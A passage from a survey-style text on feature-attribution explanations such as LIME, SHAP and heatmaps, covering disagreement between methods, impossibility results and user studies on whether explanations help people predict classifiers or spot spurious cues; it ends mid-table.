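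An explanation should sometimes change when a classifier is retrained. Suppose two words such as "Host" and "NNTP" almost always appear together in the training data. Retraining may shift the classifier's reliance from "Host" to "NNTP" without changing its accuracy. A ranking that stayed the same would then be wrong about one of the two versions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

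### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can give different lists for the same prediction. The usual measure is top-K agreement, the number of features that two lists share divided by K. If two top-five lists share three words, their agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. Garreau and Mardaoui instead divided by the number of features on at least one list, which would give 3/7 = 0.43. Two random lists of 5 words from a 20-word text have an average agreement of 0.25 by chance, and agreement is always 1 when K equals the length of the text.

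Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. One participant had seen "bankruptcy" count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The participant would trust the prediction only given the first explanation.

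The team then measured disagreement among six methods. For text, they explained a news classifier's predictions for 7,600 sentences and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared in the same position on both lists. This measure is strict, because two lists that share 10 of their 11 words score zero if one has a new word at the top and the shared words are each one place lower. Those lists would score 10/11 on top-K agreement, which counts shared words regardless of position. Two gradient-based methods reached 0.61 on that measure, which the paper gives as an example of better agreement.

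For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a top-K agreement of 0.95, much higher than in any of the text results. But the researchers used hand-drawn outlines of the objects in each photograph as the patches, and there are usually only a few of these, so the top-K lists from two methods can't differ much. When the same team compared gradient methods pixel by pixel, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

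Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations of a prediction about a criminal defendant. In 33% of cases, participants preferred a method for general reasons such as its theory or how recent it was, and in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would have led people to reject the list that exposed the newsgroup classifier. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, only two suggested using a measure of faithfulness to resolve them.

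Newer studies still find substantial disagreement:

- *PLEX* (2025) compared its own method with LIME on a classifier that detects emotions in text. The top word was the same nearly 80% of the time, but agreement fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three.
- Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues explained how a language model classified medical abstracts. On average, the words on both SHAP's and LIME's top-20 lists made up 31% of the words on at least one of them, which is what one gets when the lists share nine or ten words.
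- Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, compared the most important quarter of each microscope image according to three methods. The overlap, calculated in the same way, was 0.54 for LIME and SHAP, 0.57 for Grad-CAM and SHAP, and 0.63 for Grad-CAM and LIME. Two random quarters would score about 0.14.

The last two studies also suggest that explanations agree more when the classifier is right or more likely to be right, but the evidence is weak. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues found the least agreement for a vague category, "general pathological conditions", which the model rarely recognised. But they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, so the difference could come from the particular abstract they used.

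Bitew and colleagues found that their classifier was right 86.2% of the time when at least two methods highlighted the parasite, compared with 78.9% otherwise. They judged whether a method had highlighted the parasite by using a box that a person had drawn around it, which a clinic would not have for a new blood sample. A method also needed an overlap of at least 0.5 with the box, which is impossible for a region covering a quarter of the image if the box fills more than half.

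Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, with the same replacement values and the same kind of perturbed copies. For "not half bad, fun", Shapley values and the equal-count fit put different words first, and both calculations are correct. The paper recommends checking that two methods use the same score and features before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement.

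A single method can give contradictory explanations when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, removed patches from radar images to explain a network that marks flooded areas pixel by pixel. Changing the patches' size, shape or replacement values sometimes produced contradictory explanation maps. Replacement values are a particular problem in radar images because they can have a physical meaning. Calm water looks dark, so blacking out a patch may make it look flooded.

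Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that the classifier used the highlighted features, as Schlegel and Hänsch note. Two methods that replace features with the same badly chosen value, for example, can miss the same cue. A developer can also deliberately make a classifier's explanations look innocent, so an innocent-looking list of features is weak evidence if the developer has something to hide.

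### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some weights can't reliably answer a question that people often use them for, namely what happens to the score if a feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the weights add up to the difference between the score and the average score for the replacement inputs.
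- Linearity: if the classifier simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each weight depends only on that feature's own effect.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take many values, as a pixel's brightness can, and that some replacement values lie outside the range the user is asking about. The classifier must also belong to a family flexible enough to behave almost arbitrarily outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

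Under these assumptions, a feature can get the same weight in two classifiers that respond to it very differently near the input. Suppose two networks use only the brightness of one region, which is currently 0.5 and has a replacement value of 0. Network A's score rises steadily from 0.1 at brightness 0 to 0.5 at brightness 0.5, and continues to rise as the region gets brighter. Network B's score also starts at 0.1, but it reaches 0.7 at brightness 0.4, then drops to 0.5 at brightness 0.5 and is still falling there. Both scores are 0.4 higher at the current brightness than at the replacement value, so any complete method gives the region a weight of 0.4 in both networks. But making the region slightly brighter would raise A's score and lower B's.

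Nobody can tell A from B by looking at the weight, so no rule for interpreting it is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and weights might be more informative for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images. They tested whether they could tell from the weights which way the score would move when a pixel became brighter, and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. Every method, including LIME and plain gradients, did about as badly as random guessing. However, they treated each pixel as a separate feature, so this doesn't show how LIME performs with superpixels.

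The theorem doesn't directly apply to words either, if a word can only be present or absent. But weights for words can mislead in a similar way. "Bad" had a Shapley value of only 0.05 in "not bad", although deleting it lowered the score by 0.5.

The usual methods all still give the right answer if the classifier is linear, and the gradient does if the change to the input is small enough. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then testing the classifier directly.

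For example, a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. It can change the watermark's pixels at random, run the classifier on each version and see whether the score moves. Suppose a 5% change in a pixel could move the score by more than 1%, and the score never changes faster than the pixel does. By the paper's formula, five random tries would detect this with a probability of 92% for a single pixel. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to exceed 90%. Checking whether a verdict depends on one particular word takes only one run of the classifier with that word deleted.

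## What readers take highlighted features to mean

A weight measures something narrow about one prediction, such as how much the score falls on average when a word is missing. Readers usually have broader questions, and they can easily mistake a highlighted word or patch for the answer.

A reader may conclude that a highlighted feature was enough on its own to produce the decision. In the example of the two-word review "not bad", "not" has the largest weight, but the classifier gives "not" alone a score of only 0.4 for "positive". Readers can make the same mistake with images. If the target shape for Garreau and Mardaoui's detector spans two patches, LIME gives each patch a weight of 0.5, although the detector gives either patch alone a score of 0.

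Removing a highlighted feature does not always change the decision, though readers may expect it to. The linear classifier still labels the hotel guest's message a complaint, with a probability of 0.55, when "refund", the word with the largest weight, is removed. The network identified the goldfinch from each of three regions of the photograph separately, so covering one of them would probably not change the classification.

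Readers may also assume that the classifier ignored whatever the display leaves unmarked. If a display marks only the equal-count fit's top word, it marks "fun" in "not half bad, fun", although deleting "not" would lower the score much more. A network may miss a cat in a photograph because the lighting is poor. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that a heatmap can't mark lighting or contrast, because these don't belong to any particular pixels.

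Finally, a reader may think that the classifier understands a word or an object as a person would. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Springer and Whittaker of a program that rated the emotional tone of people's writing and highlighted important words. Users were disillusioned to learn that it scored individual words and ignored the wider context. For images, Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph that their network correctly labelled "train", with the rails highlighted. The same network also detected a train in a photograph without one, perhaps because some edges near the bottom looked like rails. A reader who saw only the first photograph might conclude that the network knows that trains run on rails.

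### How people judge shaded words

People can also misjudge the weights themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background, which was darker for higher weights. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

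The researchers chose the weights that set the colours at random instead of taking them from a real model, so a word's weight had nothing to do with its length, meaning or position. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the ratings from the colour and these other properties, allowing for workers who gave high ratings in general. If workers based their ratings only on the colours, the other properties should have had no effect.

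Colour had by far the largest effect on how important readers rated a word. Readers also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because these have a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and so did strongly positive or negative words. Ratings also depended on the shades of the other words in the sentence, and rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

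The workers' comments suggest some reasons. One gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to have the third darkest of four shades. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Marking down a feature because it seems irrelevant is a problem for anyone looking for spurious cues, since they need to notice when a full stop is heavily weighted.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who read German sentences and believed the model was checking facts. The effects of word length, sentence length and order reappeared. A third study, with 60 people, used integrated gradients weights from a real sentiment classifier. Apart from colour, word length was the only property with a significant effect in all three studies.

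The third study also tested two corrections. In the first, the researchers used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words lighter and the underrated ones darker. This stopped the ratings from gradually rising, but it replaced the effect of word length with a different distortion. The second correction was a bar chart in which long and short words get bars of the same width. It removed the effect of word length, but ratings still seemed to change over time, starting too high and then falling. Most of the other effects remained under both corrections. LIME's list of words with bars may therefore be a little easier to read accurately than its highlighted text.

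Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences. They tested, for example, whether the shade of "New" affects how important "York" seems. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random weights and 36 who saw SHAP weights for a fact-checking model.

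With random weights, the effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. If "New" was darker than "York", "York" seemed more important, as long as the shade of "York" was neither very light nor very dark. A darker neighbour outside the phrase, such as "since" in "New York since", made "York" seem less important. With SHAP weights, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, and that word sometimes made its neighbour seem more important and sometimes less. The researchers suspect that this is because SHAP weights within a sentence depend on one another.

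A correction that works for one set of weights might therefore fail for another. Jacovi and colleagues question whether tools should keep showing weights word by word, though they didn't test a new display. Grouping words, as MExGen and CafGa do, would give "New York" a single colour, but it wouldn't prevent the effects of neighbouring words outside the phrase.

### Reading intentions into a highlight

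People highlight text for a purpose. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers assume a similar purpose behind a model's highlights. They draw on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's (2017) review of research on how people explain behaviour. People ascribe intentions to one another whether or not those intentions are real, and in a 1944 experiment they even ascribed them to animated shapes.

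Jacovi and Goldberg describe two purposes that a reader might assume a highlight has. It might be a summary, made before the decision and containing everything needed to reach it, or it might be evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. If a customer disputes a decision and asks whether the model considered how sturdy a product was, and the highlight doesn't mention sturdiness, the model would seem not to have considered it if the highlight is a summary, but the customer couldn't tell either way if it is evidence.

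Jacovi and Goldberg mainly criticize a type of model built to be faithful. One component selects some words, and a second component makes the decision from those words alone. The highlights show exactly what the second component received, but they can still mislead readers, because the first component may already have made the decision. In their example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it's so short. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it was also trained to select words that people would select. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the second component answers "negative". A reader would think the model had innocently misread "disappointed", when the error came from its prejudice about Iran.

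To check whether highlights could carry hidden information of this kind, they also trained a separate classifier to guess such a model's answer from only the positions of the highlighted words. For news stories with four possible topics, it guessed correctly 35% to 42% of the time across three models, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the models used the positions to carry information, but nothing in their design prevented it.

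The proposed remedy is to make the decision from the full text first, then select words and check that they lead to the same decision on their own. Readers can safely treat these words, called a sufficient subset, as evidence but not as a summary. LIME also selects words after the decision but doesn't run this check, so its words are evidence but may not be sufficient for the same decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg reached their list of likely assumptions by reasoning, and didn't measure how many readers make each one.

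### Predicting the classifier's answers

Researchers can also test what people learn from highlights through forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output for an input. A good test doesn't show them the explanation for that input, because it would often give the answer away.

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested 64 people with technical backgrounds on a network that detects objects in photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would find the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they were shown the network's results on 12 similar examples. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

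Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the heatmaps didn't make participants more confident.

Both groups overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. Their predictions were accurate 79.4% of the time when the network correctly found the animal, but 36.7% of the time when it missed one. Heatmaps do little to explain a miss, because they usually highlight very little when the network has found no evidence.

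The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were ones a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% without. Participants mentioned background and colour less often when they had heatmaps. If the network was sensitive to the background or the lighting, the heatmaps may have drawn attention away from the right answer.

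Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME, anchors and three methods of their own. They asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the output of one of two networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people's incomes from a table of personal details. In some tests, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In others, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted the output after the input was edited. They did each test first without explanations and then with them. The researchers balanced the inputs so that knowing the true label didn't help.

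The students' accuracy on reviews was 62.7% without explanations. LIME raised it by 1.0 percentage points and anchors by 1.7, with margins of error of more than 9 points. Their accuracy on the income table was 70.7% without explanations, and LIME raised it by 11.3 points (plus or minus 8.8). Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. LIME may have helped more with the table because every row has the same columns, so what people learn from one case applies to the next, while most words in one review don't appear in another.

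One of the reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and asked the students to predict the new classification, which was negative. LIME had listed the three original words among its top five, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant was 0.91, so anyone adding up those numbers would expect the review to stay positive. The anchor was "bittersweet", which indicated that the word was enough for a positive classification but didn't show what would happen without it. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no explanation method improved on the students' earlier answers.

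The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for reviews, 4.8 out of 7, although it barely helped. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people did better with explanations they rated highly.

The explanations may have contained useful information that people failed to extract. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) replaced the students with a computer program. After training on 16 examples, the program predicted the network's output with 94% accuracy using LIME and 89% using anchors, compared with the students' 82% and 76% in the income tests. But the program had an important advantage, because it received the explanation of each case it had to predict, and the students didn't.

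### When heatmaps help

The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 people for three image tasks. Participants studied photographs together with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without heatmaps. A control group saw maps of whatever was visually striking, regardless of the classifier. The table shows how often participants were right in the last of three sessions.

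| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Type of leaf | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Visually striking areas | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| Covering one region at a time | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Heatmaps helped a great deal in the husky task, where the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. They helped somewhat with the leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and were practically useless for the ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. This is probably because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. In the husky task, people could mostly work out the answer by seeing that the evidence lay outside the animal. To predict a mistake about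 a familiar object, they need to know what the network detected in the highlighted region, which a cropped image doesn't show either.

Colin and colleagues also calculated faithfulness scores for the heatmaps, but none of the scores predicted which maps would help people. This may be because accuracy doesn't matter, or because the methods also differ in how detailed and cluttered their maps look, which could hide the benefit of greater accuracy.

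### Making the highlights wrong on purpose

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the accuracy of the highlights. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve was a random zigzag of 200 points with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added to a stretch of 30 points. The zigzag had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to spot without help. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve as important to the AI's decision.

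The researchers invented the AI and defined its answer as A for an added peak and B for an added valley, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like. In one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. At 55%, about 13 of the 30 highlighted points belonged to the random zigzag. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

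Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves, with heatmaps but without feedback, and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the highlight that was correct | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.63 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.54 | 4 |
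| 55% | 48 | 0.53 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so the heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct were almost no help. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% did no further harm, and the researchers could rule out a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% correctness is less clear, and could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. Heatmap correctness seems to matter down to some threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

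The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while many others did no better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

A fully correct heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Only 14 of the 51 people given fully correct heatmaps named this pattern. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named it, 9 described a different pattern and 2 described none. Some of these last 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, since curves are hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath.

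People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than chance. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who rated their understanding higher tended to predict better. This link mostly disappeared in the other groups, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were wrong.

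The study had no group without heatmaps. It therefore can't show whether the bad ones misled people or merely failed to help.

### What may carry over to words and images

The exact percentages probably don't apply to words or photographs. If a heatmap is half a patch too far to the left of a dog, people can still see that it's meant to mark the dog. A word list goes wrong differently, by including irrelevant words or omitting important ones, and "70% correct" has no clear meaning for a list until someone chooses a measure.

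The gap between knowing where to look and knowing the rule, as with the guitar's highlighted fretboard, is more likely to carry over to text. A highlighted "refund" is easier to identify than a property of an image patch, but readers still have to work out how the classifier uses a word. For example, "not" might count as praise in every review or only before "bad".

Baer and colleagues chose curves so that participants couldn't use what they already knew. With words and photographs, prior knowledge may help people guess the rule from an imperfect highlight, or lead them to a sensible rule that the classifier doesn't use. The imaginary AI was also always right. A real classifier may follow a bad rule, and then a correct highlight points to evidence that the reader has good reason to reject. Whether highlights help people catch such mistakes or only make them trust the classifier more is a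 separate question.

### How people turn weights into a prediction

None of these studies recorded how people reason from the weights to an answer. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) examined this reasoning for tables with five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. They compared a display of positive and negative weights with one that replaced every negative weight with zero.

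First, they asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's answers. With both positive and negative weights, all the students did roughly the same thing: they added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. Without negative weights, they used several strategies:

- Some worked out from earlier examples which class each feature supported, then added up the weights on each side.
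- Some looked up the features with the largest weights and tried to remember cases with similar values.
- Some looked for patterns in the weights alone, such as "acidity outweighs alcohol, so it's type 1". This is a mistake, because a feature's weight depends on its value.
- Some gave up on the weights and relied on a few features that had seemed useful before.

The researchers turned these strategies into a computer model of a reader, called CoAX. The simulated reader remembers earlier cases and predicts the class that the most similar ones belonged to. How much a remembered case counts depends on

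S = e^(−αd) / √t

where d is the difference between the remembered case and the new one, t is the time since the reader saw it, and α sets how strongly differences matter. A memory four times as old counts half as much. The strategies differ in what the reader stores and compares, for example all the features or only those with the largest weights.

They then tested 335 people online and matched each person's answers to the closest strategy. Another 165 people had failed a check that they understood the display. About 14% of participants seemed to be guessing. Among the rest, everyone who saw both positive and negative weights gave answers closest to the adding strategy. Of those who saw no negative weights, only 37% to 39% did so, depending on the dataset, and 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the weights altogether. The adding strategy worked best, and ignoring the weights usually worked worst.

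These shares depend on the model being right, because the researchers inferred the strategies from people's answers. CoAX generally matched people's answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. But for displays with negative weights, two of those models scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

People can also predict an answer without understanding the classifier by adding up the weights, which together roughly reproduce its score. Tests in which people no longer saw any weights therefore better show what they understood. In these tests, people who had practised with weights generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the classifier. But only 32% to 65% of those who had practised with both positive and negative weights still added up weights, now from memory.

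Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that image explanations may also be harder to interpret if they leave out negative weights, as LIME's pictures often do. They haven't tested this. Readers must also identify what each image patch shows before they can reason about it, and the model doesn't yet include this step.

Adding up the weights is less reliable when a display shows only the top few features. For the hotel guest's complaint, the three largest weights regardless of sign are +1.8, −1.5 and +1.4. With the constant of −1.1, they total 0.6, which is a probability of 0.65. The three largest positive weights and the same constant total 3.2, or a probability of 0.96. The classifier's actual probability is 0.88, so a reader shown the first set would think the decision was fairly close, while a reader shown the second would think it was nearly certain.

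## Whether the explanations help people catch wrong cues and wrong predictions

A person who can predict a classifier's answers may still not notice that it relies on a bad cue, or that one of its answers is wrong. People deciding whether to deploy the classifier need to find bad cues, and its users need to spot wrong answers. Explanations have been more helpful for finding bad cues than for spotting wrong answers, at least when the cue is easy to see and name.

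### Two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to "Atheism". The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups, so the word was just as useful there and the classifier's accuracy looked excellent. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and compared the two on 1,638 web pages about atheism or Christianity.

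| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages.

Crowd workers then chose which of the two classifiers they expected to do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker read six posts, with six highlighted words per classifier shown side by side. Two of the four groups of 100 workers saw LIME's words, and the other two saw words from a greedy method, which keeps removing the word that contributes most until the prediction changes. For each method, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts chosen by a procedure called SP-LIME.

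All four groups were good at picking the better classifier. Workers did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with chosen posts than with random ones.

There was no group without explanations. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still didn't notice the problem, so the explanations probably did help. The cue was also extremely easy to recognise, because the word "Posting" appears in the list itself and people don't need to know anything about classifiers to see that it has nothing to do with religion.

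### How SP-LIME chooses the examples

A user who can read only a few explanations should see ones that cover many of the features the classifier relies on. SP-LIME first runs LIME on every text in a collection. It then gives each word j an importance

I_j = √( Σ |W_ij| )

where W_ij is the word's weight in text i and the sum runs over all the texts. The value of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME picks the text with the highest value, then repeatedly adds the text that raises the total most, until it reaches the number of texts the user is willing to read.

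Here are four invented posts with their LIME weights:

| Post | Posting | Host | God | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | | |
| B | 0.16 | | | |
| C | | | 0.09 | |
| D | | | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Importance | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Post A comes first because it is worth 1.00, more than any other post. Post B would then add nothing, because the user has already seen "Posting". Post D comes second because it would add 0.60, while post C would add only 0.40. Posts A and D together show all four words, which two posts picked at random would do only one time in six.

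Finding the best set would take too long for a large collection, but this step-by-step choice always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible total.

SP-LIME favours common cues. If "Posting" has a weight of 0.1 in each of 220 posts, its importance is 4.7. A word with a weight of 0.4 in a single post has an importance of 0.63, so SP-LIME will probably leave that post out, even if the word alone decided the prediction. The method also needs features that recur across inputs, as words do. A superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of images to future work.

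"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested SP-LIME with a simulated user. The researchers added ten meaningless features to review data. Each was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with nearly identical validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted every meaningless feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the more accurate forest most often, and its advantage over randomly chosen examples was largest when the user saw only a few examples. The simulated user always knew which features were meaningless, which gave it a large advantage over a real user.

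### Letting crowd workers delete words

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more people worked on each of these, and five more on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds.

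The classifiers became much more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed less than 11 minutes of human work. Workers who saw posts chosen by SP-LIME removed about 200 words over the three rounds, while those who saw random posts removed 157 and improved the classifier less. The SP-LIME workers also largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them choosing 174 of the 200.

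This result is useful for cleaning up a text classifier, but it doesn't show that LIME's weights were accurate. The workers judged words by their meaning alone. They might have deleted many of the same words if they had been shown a list of those that occur much more often in one newsgroup than in the other, but the experiment didn't include such a list.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

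"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

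| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions favoured finding the flaw. The researchers had planted it, and it was easy to see and describe. The students knew from their courses that classifiers can pick up such cues, and 12 of them had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The study also had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow without the explanations on a second look at the same ten photographs, especially after a researcher had asked them the same questions twice.

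Colin and colleagues' later husky task partly answers this last objection, because real heatmaps helped people and unrelated ones didn't. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the unrelated heatmaps were included in case having any picture to study makes people pay more attention. So the explanations themselves probably helped the 2016 students too, although some of the change may still have come from the second look.

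### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who checks a new classifier usually doesn't know which cue to look for. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a background cue by placing every bird in a training set against the same kind of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network labeled pictures of empty sky "bird" and pictures of empty bamboo forest "dog" with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 explanation methods tested, including LIME, clearly marked the background.

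In a separate test, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with its predicted breed and a heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the classifiers.

| Heatmap | Sound classifier | Classifier that used the background | Classifier trained on wrong labels |
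|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were unsure about the classifier that used the background and didn't firmly reject it. That seems a little too negative, since the median rating fell from 4 to 2 for two of the three heatmaps. But some people still recommended this classifier, even though most participants said the heatmap hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so we can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed to any of these ratings.

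A second study by much the same team, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included that group. The researchers planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to an image made the network assign it to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the cues had that effect more than 10% of the time.

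Their measurements revealed two problems with heatmaps. One is that a heatmap can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has no tag, so an engineer who happens to look only at such X-rays will see nothing suspicious, however accurate the heatmap is. The heatmaps of the flawed and sound networks did differ on these X-rays, but an engineer with only one network couldn't compare them, and the difference wouldn't point to a tag anyway.

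The heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers added the tag to dog photographs and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for a network that used the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for one that ignored it. A bright tag in a heatmap was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. All four methods rely on gradients, and none reliably revealed the blurred background. LIME, which hides the tag and checks the network's score, might raise fewer false alarms, but the study didn't include it.

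The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers in the same way as in 2020. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. They tested heatmaps, TCAV (which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance), and a display of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
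|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
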